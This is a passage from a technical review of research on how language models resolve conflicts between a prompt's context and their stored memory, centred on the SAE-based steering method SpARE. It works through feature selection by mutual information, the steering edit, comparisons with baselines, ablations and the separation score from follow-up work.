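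This result shows that a probe can work well on NQ-Swap and then transfer poorly. It doesn't settle whether the probes detect oddness, because the altered year contradicted the model's memory in both groups of claims, so the comparison is about which source the model followed. Yen also trained probes directly on the biography task, and these identified with perfect accuracy, at every layer, which version of a biography an ordinary claim came from. Linear probes pick up differences in the text so easily that 90% accuracy on altered passages is not strong evidence of a dedicated conflict signal.

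### Concentration in the final layer

A related pattern appears in the final layer. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, compared prompts whose context was true with prompts whose context contradicted the model's memory. They measured how much of the last token's vector its largest entries account for:

$$S_k(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\sum_{i\in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

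$T_k$ is the set of the largest $k\%$ of entries by absolute value. In Qwen2.5-3B, this "top-5% energy" was about 0.06 higher under conflict, and the top-10% energy was about 0.05 higher. The difference was highly significant, and larger models, including Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern.

Energy also became more concentrated with harder mathematics problems, more answer options and longer contexts, so the effect is not specific to conflict. The researchers attribute it to unfamiliarity, arguing that a model spreads its activity over more dimensions when an input resembles those it mastered in training. Some of their conflicting texts are odd in themselves, such as one that says an equation shows the equality of 9 expressions.

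They also ran a test that comes close to an oddness control for this measure. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts with four kinds of context and averaged the results for each kind. The examples below come before a question about what colour mangoes are on the inside:

| Kind of context | Example | Average top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Related and true | On the inside, bananas are white. | 0.572 |
| Irrelevant and true | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | 0.582 |
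| False | On the inside, bananas are green. | 0.598 |
| Random word | Promotion | 0.760 |

False contexts raised the average by about 0.03 compared with related true ones, while random words, which contradict nothing, raised it by about 0.19. Concentration in the final layer therefore looks more like a response to unusual input than a conflict signal. Jin, Yin and colleagues also describe the effect as noisy for individual examples, so it would be a poor way to flag a single conflicting passage.

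Their comparison differs from Zhao and colleagues' comparison of kurtosis, in which every prompt contained a conflict and the vectors were more concentrated when the model answered from the context. A high value could therefore accompany a conflict, a context answer or simply a hard question.

Jin, Yin and colleagues call a vector "sparse" when its energy is concentrated in a few entries, which is different from sparsity in an SAE. Top-5% energy measures this concentration in the residual stream vector itself. SAE sparsity describes how few dictionary features are needed to rebuild that vector, and a single feature's decoder vector can spread across many entries. Suppose an SAE has two features with decoder vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). If only the first is active, with a strength of 5, it produces the vector (3, 4), which has energy in both entries even though it uses one feature.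 If both are active with a strength of 5, they produce (6, 0), which uses two features but has all its energy in one entry.

SAE training directly enforces sparse features, but the language model is not explicitly trained to produce concentrated vectors. A TopK SAE keeps the same number of features for every input, so a conflict could make the residual stream more concentrated without changing that number.

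## October 2024: how SpARE selects features and edits the model

Zhao and colleagues call their steering method SpARE, short for Sparse Auto-Encoder-based Representation Engineering. They released it in October 2024 and published it in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. SpARE selects SAE features whose activity differs between when the model answers from context and when it answers from memory, and computes a typical activation for each. To steer a new prompt, it removes the features associated with the unwanted source and adds those associated with the wanted one.

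SpARE is based on the assumption that a small set of features, rather than a single one, controls the choice between context and memory. This assumption draws on earlier work on task vectors, the idea behind the TaskVec baseline. That work had shown that a model's hidden states contain information that drives a whole task. SpARE therefore edits dozens of features per layer at once and doesn't test them one by one.

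### From answers to average activations

Like ActAdd and TaskVec, SpARE starts by sorting conflicting prompts by whether the model gave the context answer $C$ or the memory answer $M$, and recording a layer's residual stream vector at the last token, which is a colon in the prompt template. The SAE for that layer then encodes each vector $\mathbf{h}$ as a list of feature activations $\mathbf{z}$.

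Averaging the activations within each group gives $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_C$ and $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_M$. Unlike ActAdd's averages, these have one entry per feature, so SpARE can keep some entries and drop the others. Each average includes the prompts on which the feature was inactive. For example, if a feature has an activation of 5 before 80 of 100 context answers and 20 of 100 memory answers, and zero before the rest, its averages are 4 and 1.

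The team weights each prompt by the model's confidence in its answer, so that clear cases count for more. For a prompt $j$ that led to a context answer, the weight before rescaling is

$$\lambda_j = \frac{\log P(C\mid \mathbf{h}_j)}{\log P(C\mid \mathbf{h}_j) + \log P(M\mid \mathbf{h}_j)}$$

As printed, this formula does the opposite. The logarithm of a probability is negative and gets closer to zero as the probability rises, so a confident answer gets a small weight. The weight is about 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.9 for $C$ and 0.01 for $M$, and about 0.43 when they are 0.5 and 0.4. The team's code may differ from the printed formula. They report only a slight improvement over a plain average, so the choice matters little.

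### Ranking features by mutual information

Most of the SAE's 131,072 features have nothing to do with the choice between context and memory. They respond to the topic of the question, for example, or to the format of the prompt. To find the relevant ones, SpARE ranks every feature by its mutual information with the answer type:

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z}\;\sum_{y\in\{C,M\}} P(z,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

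$Z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $Y$ is the answer type. The fraction is how often an activation and an answer type occur together, divided by how often they would if they were unrelated.

The feature from the last example, active before 80 of 100 context answers and 20 of 100 memory answers, makes a simple case because it is either on or off. Of the 200 prompts, 40% have the feature on and a context answer, and 40% have it off and a memory answer. The other two combinations make up 10% each. If the feature and the answer were unrelated, each combination would make up 25%. The mutual information is therefore

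$$2\times 0.4\,\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25} + 2\times 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25} \approx 0.54 - 0.26 = 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who had to guess the answer type without seeing the feature would be right half the time, which corresponds to one bit of uncertainty. Seeing the feature raises this to 80% and leaves 0.72 bits. The measure falls off quickly for weaker associations:

| Active before context answers | Active before memory answers | Mutual information |
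|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.28 bits |
| 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.28 bits |
| 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.03 bits |
| 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0.05 bits |
| 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0 bits |

The first two rows have the same score because mutual information has no sign, so SpARE needs a separate step to decide which source a feature indicates. The fourth row shows that mutual information is biased against rare features. Whenever this feature is active, the model answers from the context, but it is active too rarely to help predict the source for most prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the feature's entropy, a measure of how much its activation varies, as a possible improvement. That would bring the rare feature's score to 0.18 and leave the first feature's at 0.28.

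Real activations are continuous, and exact values other than zero almost never repeat, so the team can't estimate the probabilities by simple counting. It instead uses *mutual_info_classif*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn that follows the nearest-neighbour method from Ross's *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (2014). Grouping similar values into bins would also allow counting, but the result would depend on the bin size, and there is no simple rule for choosing it, as Ross showed.

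For each prompt, the function finds the third-closest activation among prompts with the same answer type (three is the default setting). It then counts how many prompts of either type lie within that distance. Call this number $m$. For 200 prompts, 100 of each type, the prompt's contribution is

$$\psi(200) - \psi(100) + \psi(3) - \psi(m)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If $m$ is 3, all of the prompt's nearest neighbours have the same answer type as it does, and it contributes 0.70. If $m$ is 6, half of them have the other type, and it contributes −0.09. The estimate is the average over all prompts. Its unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits, so 0.28 bits is 0.19 nats. The unit makes no difference to the ranking.

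SAE activations are awkward for this method because most are exactly zero and therefore equally close to each other. To separate repeated values, scikit-learn adds a small amount of random noise. If a feature is zero on every prompt, its estimate depends only on this noise and may come out slightly above zero. Scikit-learn also replaces negative estimates with zero, so these errors don't cancel out when SpARE adds up the scores of all the features in the next step.

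### Choosing the set

SpARE sorts the features by their scores and keeps the top $k$, where $k$ is the smallest number that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(Z_i;Y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} I(Z_j;Y)} \ge K$$

The experimenter chooses $K$, the share of the total mutual information that the selected features must cover. For example, if five features have mutual information of 0.28, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 and $K$ is 0.8, SpARE keeps the first two, which cover 83% of the total. It selects features separately for each layer. The team prefers to set a share rather than a number of features because they expect SAEs of the same type to need similar values of $K$.

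For Gemma 2 9B, $K$ is only 0.01, or 1% of the total. If every feature had the same score, covering 1% would take 1,311 features per layer. SpARE reaches it with between 55 and 107:

| Layer | Features assigned to memory | Features assigned to context | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 45 | 62 | 107 |
| 24 | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| 25 | 18 | 37 | 55 |
| 29 | 24 | 33 | 57 |
| 30 | 26 | 31 | 57 |
| 31 | 32 | 33 | 65 |
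| All six | 163 | 238 | 401 |

Zhao and colleagues describe this as less than 0.05% of the features in the six layers, but the 401 features in their list come to 0.051%. Both figures make the set look smaller than it is in practice, because nearly all of an SAE's features are inactive on any given prompt.

The share $K$ also doesn't measure how much of the available information the chosen features hold together, because their scores can count the same information more than once. The answer type has at most one bit of uncertainty, but the scores of thousands of features can add up to far more. Two features that are always active together would each score 0.28 bits, and SpARE would keep both, although the second adds no information. Zhang and colleagues later criticised the method for treating features as independent and so keeping redundant ones.

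SpARE can also discard features that matter. Suppose the model gives a context answer when exactly one of two features is active, and a memory answer when both or neither are. If each feature is active half the time, independently of the other, each scores zero by itself, so SpARE would discard both even though together they determine the answer. Ranking features individually therefore fits poorly with the team's hypothesis that a combination of features controls the choice.

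### Assigning features to a source

To find out which source a selected feature favours, SpARE compares its average activations in the two groups. If the average is higher before context answers, the feature counts as a context feature, and its context average becomes its target. If it is higher before memory answers, it counts as a memory feature, and its memory average becomes the target:

$$z_{C,i} = \begin{cases}\bar{z}_{C,i} & \text{if selected and higher before context answers}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

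$$z_{M,i} = \begin{cases}\bar{z}_{M,i} & \text{if selected and higher before memory answers}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The feature with averages of 4 and 1 is a context feature with a context target of 4. Its memory target is 0, although it is sometimes active before memory answers. No feature has nonzero targets for both context and memory.

Comparing averages can go wrong because, as Ross points out, mutual information picks up any kind of relationship, including differences in spread. For example, a feature might always have an activation of 2 before a context answer, and be equally likely to have an activation of 0 or 4.2 before a memory answer. It would identify the answer type perfectly. Its average before memory answers would be 2.1, so SpARE would treat it as a memory feature with a target of 2.1. Steering towards memory would then raise it from 0, which occurs only before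 memory answers, to almost exactly its value before context answers. Nobody has reported how many of the selected features behave like this.

SpARE also selects features purely by correlation. It filters out features unrelated to the outcome, but like ActAdd, it can still pick up incidental differences between the two groups, such as one having more questions about dates. The edit is a causal test only of the whole set, so a successful edit doesn't show which features were responsible.

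### The edit

To steer a new prompt towards memory, SpARE first encodes the residual stream vector at the last token to get the current activations $\mathbf{z}$. It then works out how much of each context feature to remove and how much of each memory feature to add:

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\; z_{C,i}) \qquad\qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i,\; 0)$$

The minimum prevents SpARE from removing more of a feature than is present, or more than its context target. The maximum means that SpARE adds only what a feature lacks to reach its memory target, and nothing if it is already there. The decoder $g$ turns both lists back into vectors, and SpARE applies the difference to the residual stream:

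$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\left(-g(\mathbf{z}^-) + g(\mathbf{z}^+)\right)$$

The decoder's constant offset appears once with each sign and cancels out. To steer towards the context, the team swaps $z_{C,i}$ and $z_{M,i}$.

Suppose SpARE has selected two features. Feature 1 is a context feature with a target of 3, and feature 2 is a memory feature with a target of 1.5. On a new prompt, their activations are 2 and 0.5, and the strength $\alpha$ is 2.

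| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Current activation $z$ | 2 | 0.5 |
| Context target $z_C$ | 3 | 0 |
| Memory target $z_M$ | 0 | 1.5 |
| Amount to remove, $\min(z, z_C)$ | 2 | 0 |
| Amount to add, $\max(z_M - z, 0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Change at strength 2 | −4 | +2 |

Steering towards memory therefore subtracts four times the first decoder vector and adds twice the second:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - 4\,\mathbf{f}_1 + 2\,\mathbf{f}_2$$

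Steering the same prompt towards the context would give $\mathbf{h} + 2\,\mathbf{f}_1 - \mathbf{f}_2$. Each edit depends on how far the prompt already is from the relevant targets, so the two edits are not equal and opposite.

The edit also varies by prompt, whereas ActAdd adds the same vector every time. If the activations were already 0 and 1.5, steering towards memory would change nothing at any strength. If feature 1 had an activation of 5, SpARE would subtract only 3 at strength 1, because the target caps the removal.

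These limits apply before SpARE multiplies the result by $\alpha$, so they only hold for strengths up to 1. In the example, a strength of 1 would bring feature 1 to 0 and feature 2 to its target of 1.5, if editing one didn't disturb the other. A strength of 2 corresponds to values of −2 and 2.5, so it removes more of feature 1 than was there and overshoots the target for feature 2. Zhao and colleagues chose strengths between 1.8 and 3, so their edits all push the vector past the typical values that SpARE computed.

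### Why SpARE doesn't rebuild the vector

Zhao and colleagues also tried the more obvious procedure of changing the activations directly, decoding them, and replacing the original vector with the result. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero because the reconstruction leaves out whatever the SAE did not capture.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) describe the collection of SAEs that SpARE uses for Gemma 2 9B. When they replaced different parts of the model's activity with SAE reconstructions, replacing the residual stream harmed the model's predictions most, even though the reconstructions were about equally accurate everywhere. They suggest that this is because all communication between earlier and later layers goes through the residual stream, while a single attention or feed-forward block contributes only a small part of it.

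Common measures of SAE quality can understate this damage. Reconstructions from Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 SAE made the model much worse at predicting text, but the SAE still scores 98.2% on a measure that compares it with setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

SpARE adds the change produced by steering to the original vector. For the two features from the example, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no offset, suppose the original vector is (2.3, 0.4). The SAE reconstructs it as (2, 0.5), with an error of (0.3, −0.1). Steering towards memory at strength 1 changes the reconstruction by (−2, 1), to (0, 1.5). SpARE adds the same change to the original vector and gets (0.3, 1.4), which equals the steered reconstruction plus the error.

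Other papers use similar solutions. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) edits the feature activations, sets any negative ones to zero, decodes them, and adds the SAE's error back. At strength 1, this gives the same result as SpARE. At strength 2, it gives (0.3, 2.4) in the example, while SpARE gives (−1.7, 2.4) because it keeps subtracting feature 1 after that feature reaches zero. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) also avoids reconstructions, by adding the decoder vectors of individual features to the residual stream.

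The team also chose to edit $\mathbf{h}$ because the edit can take a feature below zero. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so an edit to $\mathbf{z}$ could only reduce a feature to zero, and $\alpha$ would lose much of its effect on removals. However, a strongly edited $\mathbf{h}$ may be unlike anything the model produces by itself.

### Settings and costs

The team tuned the settings on the 128 held-out questions for each model and dataset. They first fixed the strength $\alpha$ at 1 and tried values of $K$ from 0.01 to 0.1, then fixed $K$ at 0.07 and tried values of $\alpha$ from 1 to 3. They chose the values that most often switched the model's answer from one source to the other, so they did not directly select for leaving other answers unchanged.

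| Model | Layers edited | $K$ | Strength towards context | Strength towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12 to 15 of 32 | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13 to 16 of 32 | 0.07 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 to 25 and 29 to 31 of 42 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.8 |

For Llama 3 8B, the edited layers lie roughly between the peak of the conflict signal and the peak of the source-choice probes. The team didn't try other layers for Llama 2 7B because it had no public SAEs.

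The SpARE team attributes Gemma's different settings to its SAEs, which were trained differently and produce much sparser activations. The Llama SAEs may also be less sparse in use than they were in training. The paper lists ReLU as the activation function for both Llama models' SAEs, but the team trained the Llama 2 SAEs with TopK, and Zhang and colleagues list the public Llama 3 SAEs as TopK too. If SpARE encodes with ReLU, it keeps every positive activation, including many that TopK would set to zero.

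SpARE needs relatively few examples, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that it needs at least 128. Steering improved as the number of examples used to compute the mutual information scores rose from 8 to 128, and only slightly after that. The average activations had to be computed from at least 64 examples to help at all.

Eight prompts are too few to rank the features reliably. If every feature were on or off with equal probability, each would have a 1 in 128 chance of matching the answer types of 8 prompts perfectly or being their exact opposite, so about 1,024 of the 131,072 features would do so by luck. Real features are mostly off, so the true number would be smaller, but any such feature would tie with the best genuine ones. With 128 prompts, a perfect match by chance is practically impossible, although weaker chance associations remain.

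Once the targets are ready, steering adds little computation. SpARE edits only the last token of the prompt, so the model runs once per answer token, without the second run that context-aware decoding requires. SpARE doesn't edit the later answer tokens, but the attention blocks can still bring them information from the edited position. The SAEs do take up memory, because with 4,096 dimensions and 131,072 features, the encoder and decoder together have about 1.1 billion weights per layer. ReLU and JumpReLU treat each feature separately, so an engineer could keep only the weights for the selected features, but TopK has to compare all the features to find the largest activations.

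Most of the computing power SpARE requires goes into training the SAEs. The team calls SpARE "training-free", which is true only if someone has already trained an SAE for each layer to be edited. For Llama 2 7B, the team had to train the SAEs themselves, using 10 billion tokens of text. Each layer took about 300 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so the four layers they edited would have taken about 1,200 hours. For Gemma 2 9B, they could download the SAEs because Lieberum and colleagues had trained them on every layer. That project produced more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models and took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

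## How far SpARE changed the models' answers

Zhao and colleagues tested SpARE on Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using the conflicting passages from NQ-Swap and Macnoise. They steered each model towards its memory in one test and towards the context in another. Three worked examples that favoured neither source came before each question. They repeated the tests with five sets of examples, used the same sets for every method, and averaged the exact-match scores.

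On NQ-Swap, steering towards memory raised Llama 3 8B's memory answers from 26.6% to 47.5%, and steering towards the context raised its context answers from 42.7% to 77.7%. SpARE also made the answers less sensitive to the worked examples. Across the five sets of neutral examples, the standard deviation of the context score fell from 8.4 points without steering to 1.2 with SpARE.

### Comparison with the baselines

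The baselines include TaskVec, ActAdd, CAD and worked examples that consistently follow one source. They also include SEA, which edits activations and has a linear and a nonlinear version, and DoLa, which contrasts the last layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. The first table gives the percentage of memory answers when steering towards memory.

| Towards memory | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 2 7B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
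|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.6 | 22.2 | 26.3 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 17.1 |
| TaskVec | 24.2 | 24.9 | 29.9 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 28.9 |
| ActAdd | 37.9 | 31.4 | 27.7 | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.8 |
| SEA, linear | 21.0 | 23.7 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 28.1 |
| SEA, nonlinear | 13.6 | 16.7 | 23.8 | 14.2 | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| DoLa | 25.5 | 16.5 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 15.7 | 19.8 |
| CAD | 33.7 | 31.2 | 41.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 | 33.2 |
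| Worked examples | 43.7 | 31.7 | 43.1 | 29.5 | 31.2 | 21.9 |
| SpARE | 47.5 | 43.8 | 44.1 | 30.7 | 35.4 | 35.5 |

The second gives the percentage of context answers when steering towards the context.

| Towards context | NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | Macnoise, Llama 2 7B | Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 42.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 69.4 | 62.4 | 59.3 |
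| TaskVec | 41.9 | 38.3 | 45.5 | 88.5 | 86.9 | 59.3 |
| ActAdd | 51.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| SEA, linear | 43.6 | 47.7 | 53.0 | 69.8 | 67.3 | 60.3 |
| SEA, nonlinear | 57.1 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.5 |
| DoLa | 44.3 | 33.5 | 15.9 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 23.3 |
| CAD | 65.7 | 54.7 | 63.1 | 78.7 | 70.1 | 64.1 |
| Worked examples | 73.4 | 63.3 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| SpARE | 77.7 | 69.3 | 73.8 | 92.2 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

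SpARE has the highest score in all twelve comparisons, but its lead over the next-best method varies from 0.4 to 23.8 percentage points:

| | Lead towards memory | Lead towards context |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B | 3.8 over worked examples | 4.3 over worked examples |
| NQ-Swap, Llama 2 7B | 12.1 over worked examples | 6.0 over worked examples |
| NQ-Swap, Gemma 2 9B | 1.0 over worked examples | 3.6 over worked examples |
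| Macnoise, Llama 3 8B | 1.2 over worked examples | 3.8 over TaskVec |
| Macnoise, Llama 2 7B | 4.2 over worked examples | 0.4 over TaskVec |
| Macnoise, Gemma 2 9B | 2.4 over CAD | 23.8 over CAD |

SpARE's four smallest leads, from 0.4 to 2.4 points, are each within one standard deviation of its own score or the other method's. Since every method used the same five sets of examples, comparing the methods on each set would be more informative, but the paper lists only averages.

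SpARE's main advantage is that it works consistently, while each of the closest competing methods fails in some setting. Worked examples came second throughout NQ-Swap, but on Macnoise they reduced context answers in all three models, even though they showed the model how to follow altered passages. TaskVec raised context answers on Macnoise by 19 points for Llama 3 8B and 25 for Llama 2 7B, but it had no effect on Gemma 2 9B there and slightly lowered all three models' context scores on NQ-Swap. Its success with the Llama models is surprising, because it erases the information about each question stored at the last token.

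According to the abstract, SpARE outperforms other methods that edit activations by 10% and contrastive decoding, the family that includes CAD and DoLa, by 15%. Its unweighted average lead over CAD across the twelve comparisons is 10.9 points. That lead is larger when steering towards the context (15.3 points) than towards memory (6.4 points), although Zhao and colleagues write that SpARE outperforms contrastive decoding especially when steering towards memory.

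Part of SpARE's lead may come from editing more layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of using an SAE. The team tried the other activation edits at different layers and reported the best result for each, but TaskVec replaces the vector at only one layer, while SpARE edits four layers in the Llama models and six in Gemma. SpARE's gains also varied more when Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran it on four instruction-tuned models in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*. On NQ-Swap, the gains ranged from 2.7 to 44.5 points when steering towards memory and from 3.3 to 17.7 points when steering towards the context.

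### Which answers changed

An overall score includes answers that were already right as well as those that switched, so Zhao and colleagues also counted how many answers on NQ-Swap switched from context to memory and vice versa. SpARE switched answers more effectively than the contrastive decoding methods and the other activation edits. Every method was worse at switching answers to memory than to context, which the team attributes to the models' general tendency to follow the context.

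The researchers then steered each model towards the source it had already chosen, which should leave its answers unchanged. SpARE preserved about as many answers as worked examples did. CAD preserved the most context answers but lost many memory answers. All of these prompts contained a conflict between context and memory, so the test can't show how SpARE affects prompts without one. Zhang and colleagues later tested such prompts and found that SpARE reduced Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on NQ-Swap from 100% to 76.8%.

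Some of the gain in context answers came from answers that had originally matched neither the context nor the model's memory. On NQ-Swap, Llama 3 8B originally gave the context answer 42.7% of the time and the memory answer 26.6% of the time. If SpARE had kept all the context answers and converted all the memory answers, the context score would have been 69.3%. It was 77.7%, so at least 8.4 points came from answers that had matched neither. For the other five combinations of model and dataset, the same calculation gives minimums between 1.5 and 12 points. SpARE may have corrected these answers, or only changed their wording enough for exact match to accept them.

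No score for steering towards memory reached 50%. The choice of test questions may partly explain this. The paper describes a closed-book check for the held-out questions but not for the test questions, and if a model never learned the original answer, steering it towards memory can't produce that answer.

### One layer at a time

Zhao and colleagues also edited single layers of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. SpARE worked best in the middle layers, where the conflict probes were also most accurate. They take this as support for a practical system that steers a model once a probe detects a conflict, although they did not test probing and steering together.

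The overlap doesn't show that SpARE acts on the conflict signal, because an edit could work best in the middle layers for other reasons. In the early layers, the last token's representation contains little information about the question or the passage, so there is less of a choice to influence. In the last layers, few attention and feed-forward blocks remain to respond to the edit. "Middle" is also a loose description for Gemma, since the main experiment edited layers as high as layer 31 of 42.

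### Removing features without adding any

To find out which parts of SpARE's edit matter, the team tried leaving some out, again on NQ-Swap:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the unwanted source's features only | 0% in both directions |
| Add the wanted source's features only | worse than no steering |
| Remove and add the same amounts for every prompt | about the same as no steering |

The zeros mean that no memory answers remained after context features were removed, and no context answers remained after memory features were removed. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SpARE effectively removes the features behind the original behaviour. If so, those features are necessary for the choice between context and memory.

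However, the memory answers also disappeared, and removing features that are necessary only for context answers should have left them intact. Perhaps some of the features are necessary for giving any short answer. Alternatively, the edit may damage the model by pushing the vector so far from its usual range that the later layers can't use it. This second explanation is plausible if the team kept the strengths from the main experiment, because those remove more of a feature than is present.

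Damage could also explain why removal and addition work together but not separately. Context features and memory features may share a component that doesn't affect the choice between context and memory. Suppose their decoder vectors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and only the second coordinate affects the choice. Removing two units of the context feature changes the residual stream by (−1.6, −1.2), and adding two units of the memory feature changes it by (1.6, −1.2). Either edit alone disturbs the first coordinate, but together they change the residual stream by (0, −2.4), which affects only the choice.

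Reading the outputs would help separate the two explanations. A model that names a third country has lost less than one that produces gibberish, but exact match scores both as zero. Another check is to remove the same number of random features that are about as active as the selected ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports this control for tasks a model learns from examples in its prompt. In one case, setting nine selected features to zero at the last token cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while doing the same to random sets left it at 93.6% on average. Zhao and colleagues report no random control, so their zero scores are weak evidence that the particular features they removed are necessary for choosing a source.

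The version with fixed amounts casts doubt on the team's explanation for SpARE's success. It adds the same vector to every prompt, as ActAdd does, but builds that vector from the selected features alone. It had almost no effect, whereas ActAdd raised Llama 3 8B's memory answers by 11 points and its context answers by 9. If ActAdd falls short because its vector is dense, the fixed version should have done better than ActAdd. Adjusting the edit to each prompt therefore seems to matter at least as much as selecting features, unless the fixed version needed a different strength.

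### The conflict signal and kurtosis after steering

Zhao and colleagues next edited only layer 15 of Llama 3 8B and applied their conflict probes to the edited model. Steering towards memory immediately made the probes worse at distinguishing conflicting prompts from supporting ones, and steering towards the context made them better.

SpARE selected its features by comparing context answers with memory answers, all from prompts that contained a conflict. Editing these features still affected the conflict probes, which suggests that the conflict signal and the source choice overlap in the residual stream, at least as the probes measure them.

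The overlap may come from the probes' training data. The model nearly always gives the memory answer when the passage supports it, but often gives the context answer when the passage contradicts it. A probe can therefore partly succeed by detecting which source the model is about to follow. Steering towards memory would then make the probe less accurate even if the model still represented the conflict. To avoid this, researchers could train a probe only on questions that the model answers from memory whichever passage it is given.

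The speed of the change reveals little about how the model works. An edit directly changes the score of a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{h}'\cdot\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w} + (\mathbf{h}'-\mathbf{h})\cdot\mathbf{w}$$

The score changes at the edited layer whenever the last term isn't zero, before any later block has responded.

Kurtosis, the measure of concentration, changed in later layers. Steering towards the context raised it sharply from layer 19, four layers above the edit, and steering towards memory lowered it. Without steering, kurtosis is also higher for context answers than for memory answers from about that layer. The delay suggests that the model's later layers produced the difference in response to the edit, much as they do without steering. Unusual input can also make activity more concentrated, but that wouldn't explain why steering towards memory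 made it less concentrated.

Neither measurement shows whether the model uses the conflict signal to choose a source. To test that, researchers would have to remove the direction that a conflict probe detects and check whether the answers change.

### Limits of the experiment

All the questions have short factual answers, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether SpARE would work for multi-step questions, complex reasoning or long texts. SpARE edits only the last token of the prompt, so its influence might fade over a long answer. The swapped and rewritten passages are also artificial, whereas a real outdated article may differ from the model's memory in several related facts at once.

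The team selected features and tuned settings on the same datasets they used for testing, so some of the features may respond to peculiarities of one dataset. They did not report whether features chosen on NQ-Swap also steer answers on Macnoise. The paper also does not make clear whether the team used activations from any of the test questions to select the features.

A user has to choose in advance whether SpARE steers the model toward its context or its memory, and the scoring counts only the answer from that source as correct. In practice, both sources may be wrong, or the most useful answer may point out that they disagree. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the decision may not be binary, and suggest that another model could act as a critic.

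## July 2025: steering with one feature at a time

SpARE edits dozens of features per layer at once, so a successful edit doesn't show what any one of them does. In *Sparse Latents Steer Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested features individually. They studied how the model chooses between context and memory, and how it refuses, answering "Unknown" because it finds nothing relevant in the passage. Some of their tests covered only refusal, so those results don't directly concern the choice between context and memory.

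The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs came from a public collection covering every layer, which He, Shu and colleagues presented in *Llama Scope* (2024). Each SAE has 32,768 features, and about 50 of them are active on a typical token.

### The separation score

Like Zhao and colleagues, the team sorted prompts by the model's behaviour and recorded the features at the last token. For the choice of source, the *separation score* of feature $i$ is

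$$s_i = \frac{n_{C,i}}{N_C} - \frac{n_{M,i}}{N_M}$$

$N_C$ is the number of prompts that led to context answers, and $n_{C,i}$ is the number of those prompts on which feature $i$ was active. $N_M$ and $n_{M,i}$ are the same counts for memory answers. A feature that is active before every context answer and no memory answer scores 1, and a feature with the reverse pattern scores −1. The refusal score compares refusals with other answers in the same way.

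The method comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, who used it to find features that are active on names a model recognises, or on names it doesn't. Unlike mutual information, the separation score has a sign, so it shows which behaviour a feature goes with. However, it ignores how strongly the feature is active:

| Before context answers | Before memory answers | Separation score | Mutual information |
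|---|---|---|---|
| active in 80 of 100 | active in 20 of 100 | 0.6 | 0.28 bits |
| active in 20 of 100 | active in 80 of 100 | −0.6 | 0.28 bits |
| active in 60 of 100 | active in 40 of 100 | 0.2 | 0.03 bits |
| active in 10 of 100 | active in none | 0.1 | 0.05 bits |
| always active, between 5 and 7 | always active, between 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 bit |

The feature in the last row predicts the source perfectly, but its separation score is zero because it is active on every prompt. Such features may well exist. All the prompts end with the same word and a colon, so some features are probably active at that position every time, and their strength could indicate which source the model will use. Ferrando and colleagues had a similar concern when they looked for signs of uncertainty, and they replaced the separation score with a t-statistic, which divides the difference between the average activations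 by its standard error.

The score also depends on the threshold above which a feature counts as active. He and colleagues trained their SAEs with TopK and then replaced it with a fixed threshold. If a feature's activation is usually close to that threshold, a slight change in activation can produce a large separation score.

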